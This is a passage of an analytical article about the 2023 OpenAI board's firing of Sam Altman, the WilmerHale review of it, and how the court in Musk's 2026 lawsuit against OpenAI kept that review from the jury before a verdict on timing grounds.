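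Sutskever spent months collecting evidence, but he was preparing accusations rather than investigating them. He did not recall any discussion with the other directors about speaking to the people the memo named. When Eddy asked why he had not approached them himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." On this evidence, WilmerHale's phrase "without a full inquiry" if anything overstates how much the board investigated.

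Altman's testimony bears on the finding that he had no opportunity to respond. According to Lopatto's (2026) live blog of the trial, he recalled telling the directors that, if this was their decision, it was "a terrible way to execute it", and that they answered it was too late to stop. Altman had an obvious interest in this version, but it agrees with Sutskever's explanation of why he kept the memo from Altman. The failure to hear Altman's side was deliberate, at least in part, because at least one director feared that any warning would let him defeat the attempt.

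The same fear helps explain why the directors told others so little. According to Hagey, they were counting on Murati's support but did not tell her why they had fired Altman, even as they asked her to take over. They also said little in public, largely to protect her as a source. As a result, Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence, ended up asking them to justify the decision.

Sutskever's deposition also supports WilmerHale's finding that the directors did not expect to destabilize the company. He testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". But under questioning by Eddy, he recalled Toner telling executives after the firing that allowing OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. She was responding, once the crisis had begun, to executives who said the company would collapse without Altman. Her remark suggests how much risk she was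 prepared to accept by then, but not that she had foreseen the danger.

The "internal management challenges" that the directors hoped to ease are also easier to identify now. Murati testified that Altman undermined her in her job and set executives against one another. According to Hagey's article, Brockman, who reported to Murati, went around her to Altman when they disagreed. The article also said that after Murati complained about Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If this is accurate, the management and candour problems overlapped, because Altman's treatment of Murati also limited what the directors could learn.

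Neither side seriously disputes the loss of trust. McCauley described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and Toner described the same thing in 2024. Altman told the jury of a breakdown of trust, wording that both sides can accept because it blames neither.

### Whether safety played a part

WilmerHale found that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Toner had said something similar before the review began. In her statement on leaving the board, she wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI’s work" (Fortune, 2023). Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had blamed the firing on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a philanthropic movement in which many people worry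 about dangerous AI (Fortune, 2023). Toner had some reason to play down safety while critics were calling the directors zealots, but nothing in the later testimony contradicts her on the pace of development.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The opening accusations in Sutskever's memo concern lying and the mistreatment of executives, not dangerous technology. Murati said her concern was contradictory statements, so by her account safety was not the main problem, even though her clearest example involved a safety review. thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, has argued since 2023 that the story of a revolt by safety advocates was false and that Altman's allies had largely spread it.

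Toner and McCauley, however, wrote in 2024 that Altman's conduct had undermined "internal safety protocols", and Toner said he had repeatedly misinformed the board about them. The dispute over the GPT-4 enhancements was about whether a safety board had approved them. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors about the breach. McCauley testified that she had growing doubts about the OpenAI board's oversight of the business when "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

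Musk's lawyers brought out this evidence because they wanted to persuade the jury that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. But Toner and McCauley had made the central complaint two years earlier, in an article they wrote for their own reasons.

These accounts are consistent with each other if the directors were worried about how much they could find out. None of them has said publicly that they fired Altman because a particular product was too dangerous to release. But they believed he had given them wrong information about the procedures meant to catch dangerous products, and at least McCauley thought such information was about to matter more. WilmerHale's finding holds if it means only that fear of unsafe products did not drive the decision, but what two of the four directors have said is hard to reconcile with the broader reading that safety had nothing to do with it.

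### Matters the summary does not mention

The summary contains no finding on any of the episodes that Toner, McCauley and Murati described. The committee did not need to publish findings on all of them, and some depended on confidential conversations. But it could have said briefly whether anyone told the directors about the release of ChatGPT in advance, and Taylor and Summers were willing to discuss that release in a letter less than three months after the summary.

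The committee also published nothing about Altman's financial interests. Toner complained that he had not disclosed his ownership of the startup fund, and McCauley gave evidence that directors worried more generally about undisclosed conflicts of interest. According to Hagey, Altman said he held the fund temporarily and for tax reasons. That might justify the arrangement, but it would not explain why the directors did not know about it. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy on the day it published the summary, but did not say why.

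At the trial, Molo pressed Altman about his other investments, including a roughly one-third stake in Helion Energy, a nuclear-energy start-up that is due to supply electricity for OpenAI's data centres. SiliconANGLE valued the stake at around $1.6 billion. The questions were meant to damage Altman, and owning shares in a supplier is not misconduct if the board knows and someone else approves the deal. It is unclear whether WilmerHale looked at these holdings or whether they played a part in the firing.

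The summary also omits the weekend after the firing. McCauley said the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever gave first-hand testimony that on that Saturday or Sunday the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a proposal to merge the two companies, with Anthropic taking over the leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it. He recalled that the other directors were much more receptive, Toner most of all, but he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

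The proposal Sutskever described came after the vote, when the directors were looking for someone who could run a company whose staff were threatening to leave. He had heard only speculation about earlier contact. His evidence therefore does not show that the directors had a competitor in mind from the start, as Eddy's questions about Toner's links to people close to Anthropic suggested.

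## How a federal court treated the review, 2025 to 2026

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in February 2018 and sued in federal court in August 2024. His two main claims at trial were that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use his donations for the charitable purpose he gave them for, and had unjustly enriched themselves by moving the nonprofit's technology and staff into a business. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. According to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026), he sought as much as $134 billion.

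Musk's lawyers had several uses for the firing, although it came more than five years after he left the board and had nothing to do with his donations. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that they cited it as evidence that Altman and Brockman were dishonest and no longer served the charity's mission. Microsoft's help in bringing Altman back supported their case that the company had too much influence over the nonprofit. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman from his posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026), so Altman's fitness to lead was itself at issue. Jurors also needed to judge Altman's credibility because he was going to testify.

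OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to tell the jury that a well-known law firm had investigated the firing and that the board had then kept Altman.

### The discovery orders of 2025

In July 2025 Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge who handled disputes over pretrial evidence, ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the firing. He agreed that they were "relevant" to Musk's charitable trust and fraud claims (Eslinger, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, 2025). He also granted Musk's request for evidence about alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman (MLex, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*, 2025).

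Neither account of the order mentions WilmerHale. Musk could not have obtained the firm's files just by showing they were relevant, because federal rules exempt privileged material from discovery. Besides attorney-client privilege, a related rule protects much of what lawyers prepare with litigation in mind. Neither protects the underlying facts or documents that existed before the lawyers were involved. If Altman sent a director a misleading email in 2023, for example, Musk could normally obtain it even if WilmerHale had later read it, but the firm's advice to the committee about it would normally stay confidential.

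Sutskever's memo about Brockman was a document of the first kind, written before the review began. Musk's lawyers still lacked it when they questioned Sutskever on October 1, 2025. Later that month Hixson ordered him to hand it over and to sit for a second deposition about his financial stake in OpenAI. Hixson reasoned that until Sutskever testified, Musk's lawyers could not have known that a "self-deleting" memo was still available. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) describes Brockman as the memo's author, but Sutskever's deposition indicates that Sutskever wrote it.

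Musk's side could therefore obtain much of what the directors had relied on without learning how WilmerHale assessed it. OpenAI very probably withheld at least some of the firm's work. Musk complained in 2026 of "selective privilege disclosures", which makes sense only if OpenAI had disclosed some things about the review and withheld others. It is less clear whether Hixson upheld the privilege in a disputed ruling or Musk's lawyers did not pursue the issue.

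### The ruling of March 25, 2026

On February 24, 2026, two months before the trial, Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to keep WilmerHale's investigation and findings from the jury. His lawyers relied partly on a rule that lets judges exclude evidence likely to unfairly sway or confuse jurors, according to PYMNTS. The next day, the parties exchanged briefs on this and other disputed evidence (Koenig, 2026, *Musk, OpenAI Spar Over AG OKs, Altman Firing, AI Safety*). Gonzalez Rogers held a hearing on March 13 and issued her written order on March 25.

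In its order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed three objections from Musk: that the evidence was unduly prejudicial, that it contained hearsay, and that OpenAI had selectively disclosed privileged material. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not set out OpenAI's reply, but she referred to its "reliance" on the investigation, which suggests that the company wanted to show it had acted on independent advice.

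The judge granted the motion in part and denied it in part. Witnesses could tell the jury that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but defense witnesses could not testify that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation upon which OpenAI relied". OpenAI also could not strengthen its position by describing the scope or nature of the work.

The judge thought it "neither surprising nor controversial" that an organisation would rely on its lawyers, so jurors could hear that much without being misled. Anything more, she reasoned, "would require a mini-trial on the investigation itself". If Taylor had told the jury that the review was independent and thorough, Musk's lawyers would have been entitled to ask who proposed him as a director, whom WilmerHale interviewed and what the committee left out. The jury might have spent a long time on those questions without getting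 closer to deciding whether OpenAI had misused a charity's assets.

Gonzalez Rogers also saw no basis for admitting the five exhibits attached to the motion. They were a set of board resolutions, the March 8, 2024 press release, two exhibits of emails about the media coverage, and a social media post by Murati. The press release contained the summary, so the jury would not see the only official account of the findings.

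Atkins (2026), in *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial*, reported that the judge had excluded the investigation. That is nearly right in practice, but the judge did allow a bare mention of lawyers. The exclusion was also conditional. If one side raised an excluded subject (which "opens the door"), the other could ask the judge, out of the jury's hearing, to reconsider. For example, if a witness for Musk had claimed that nobody ever looked into the firing, OpenAI could have asked to correct that with evidence of the review. Either side could also use excluded material to challenge a witness's credibility, after discussing it with the judge.

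Musk got most of what he wanted. Gonzalez Rogers kept the review out of the trial, but she did not rule on its quality or on whether it was biased. She excluded it because testing its quality would have taken up too much of the trial, which was about something else.

### Why a published summary can be hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as evidence that it is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The rule has many exceptions, but when a document reports what other people said, the document and the statements it reports each need one.

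The summary was produced in at least three steps. Directors and employees spoke to WilmerHale, WilmerHale reported conclusions to the committee, and the committee put those conclusions into its own words. Taylor, who was on the committee, could have answered questions about the last step, but he could not have said from his own knowledge why the lawyers believed one witness over another, or whether a witness had told them the truth.

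Gonzalez Rogers did not rule separately on Musk's hearsay objection to the review, but she excluded comparable material in the same order. She ruled that press releases about the California and Delaware attorneys general's decisions not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 were hearsay with no applicable exception. She also noted that no one from either office was due to testify, so evidence of those decisions would allow a "one-sided presentation" that Musk could not test by cross-examination. OpenAI would have faced much the same difficulty with the WilmerHale findings unless it called the lawyers who made them.

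Gonzalez Rogers held Musk to the same standard. His lawyers wanted to use deposition testimony in which McCauley responded to passages from The Wall Street Journal's reconstruction of the firing. The judge excluded it because no trial witness had written the article. She allowed questions about the Economist article by Toner and McCauley because they could testify about their own writing. The jury could therefore hear the two former directors questioned about their published criticism of OpenAI, but could not hear the committee's published account of the review.

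A statement is not hearsay if it is offered only to show that someone heard it and acted on it. OpenAI could therefore have tried to offer the findings as evidence of what Taylor and Summers knew when they endorsed Altman's return, and so of whether they acted in good faith, even if the findings were wrong. Gonzalez Rogers ruled out this use too by barring testimony about an independent investigation on which OpenAI had relied.

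The hearsay rule also generally bars a party from using its own out-of-court statements to prove its case, but its opponent can use them against it. Musk could therefore have argued for admitting a helpful sentence from the summary, such as the finding that trust between Altman and the prior Board had broken down. Instead, he asked the court to exclude the whole subject, presumably because the other findings would have been admitted too.

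### Publishing the conclusions and keeping the record

OpenAI could waive its privilege, but it is less clear whether publishing the summary did so. A client who reveals its lawyers' advice can lose protection for what it revealed, and sometimes for related material. Courts tend to be more cautious about ordering the release of that related material when the client spoke only to the press and has not used the advice in litigation. Otherwise, a company that announced the result of an internal investigation would risk having to disclose every interview in it.

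Relying on the advice in court is much riskier for the client. Judges often say that a party cannot use privilege as both a sword and a shield, meaning it cannot cite its lawyers' conclusions to win a case and then withhold the material they were based on. If OpenAI had told the jury that WilmerHale's findings justified keeping Altman, Musk would have had a good argument for obtaining the interview notes and any record of the briefings.

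His objection to "selective privilege disclosures" concerned this problem. Gonzalez Rogers could have made OpenAI choose between disclosing the file and dropping the evidence. Instead, she ruled that OpenAI could not use the conclusions to support its case, which removed the main reason for forcing it to disclose the work behind them. She did not decide whether the March 2024 press release had waived any privilege.

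This outcome was tolerable for both sides in the lawsuit, but it was a missed opportunity for anyone who wanted to know what WilmerHale had found, because a contested trial was the most likely way for an outsider with legal powers to examine the review.

### The trial without the review

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Taylor, the obvious person to describe the review, took the stand on May 11 as OpenAI's first witness and finished the next morning.

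Press accounts of Taylor's testimony don't mention it. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported what he said about the membership of OpenAI's boards. Lopatto noted his evidence on the company's losses, its restructuring and Musk's attempt to buy it through his own AI company, xAI. These accounts are selective, so Taylor may have made the brief reference to lawyers that the order allowed. A longer description would have broken the order unless Musk's side had first opened the door.

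Jurors did hear evidence on several points in the summary from witnesses whom lawyers could question. Altman acknowledged a breakdown of trust, which closely matches WilmerHale's first finding. Lopatto reported Sutskever saying that the directors had chosen the phrase "not consistently candid" carefully, which gives some support to the finding that the November post reflected their real reasons. Nadella called the directors' handling of the firing "amateur city".

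The jury also heard testimony that the prior Board had followed bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman, Atkins (2026) reported after the trial in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*. The experts Atkins consulted thought poor governance was a more likely explanation. WilmerHale had interviewed advisors to the prior Board, but the committee published nothing about the advice they gave.

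Both sides called experts to testify in person about how a board should behave. OpenAI called John Coates, a Harvard law professor, to answer David Schizer. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), Coates said Schizer's testimony was repeatedly in error or flatly wrong. The reported examples concern the nonprofit's dealings with its own business and with Microsoft, not a board's power to dismiss a chief executive.

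### The verdict of May 18, 2026

The nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed Musk's claims, including the one against Microsoft, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

The legal ground was the statute of limitations, which sets a deadline for bringing a claim, here two or three years. Musk filed his complaint on August 5, 2024 and an amended version on November 14, 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). Devtake, a technology site, gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022 and November 14, 2021, which fit those filing dates.

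All three dates fall before the board fired Altman in November 2023, so the question of timing depended on what had happened, and what Musk had reason to know, well before the firing.

The jury did not decide whether Altman had been candid with the prior Board. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Even a verdict on the merits would not have settled the matter directly, because the claims concerned the use of charitable assets. Whether or not jurors believed that Altman had misled his directors, they could have decided either way on whether he had breached a trust with Musk.

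Law360 nevertheless wrote that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, the word headlines had used about the review two years earlier. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". Sarah Eddy, an OpenAI trial lawyer, told The American Lawyer (2026) that the timing defense "largely overlapped" with the defense on the merits. She had an interest in making the win look substantial, but she may well be right, since both defenses depended on what Musk knew about OpenAI's plans in its early years. The overlap does not extend to Altman's dealings with the board in 2023.

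Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this would be difficult, because the timing of his claims was a question of fact and the jury had ample evidence on it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). An appeal would also be unlikely to bring the review back before a court, because Musk had won most of his motion to exclude it and OpenAI had won the case without it. The ruling on WilmerHale's work would matter again only if the appeal led to a new trial.
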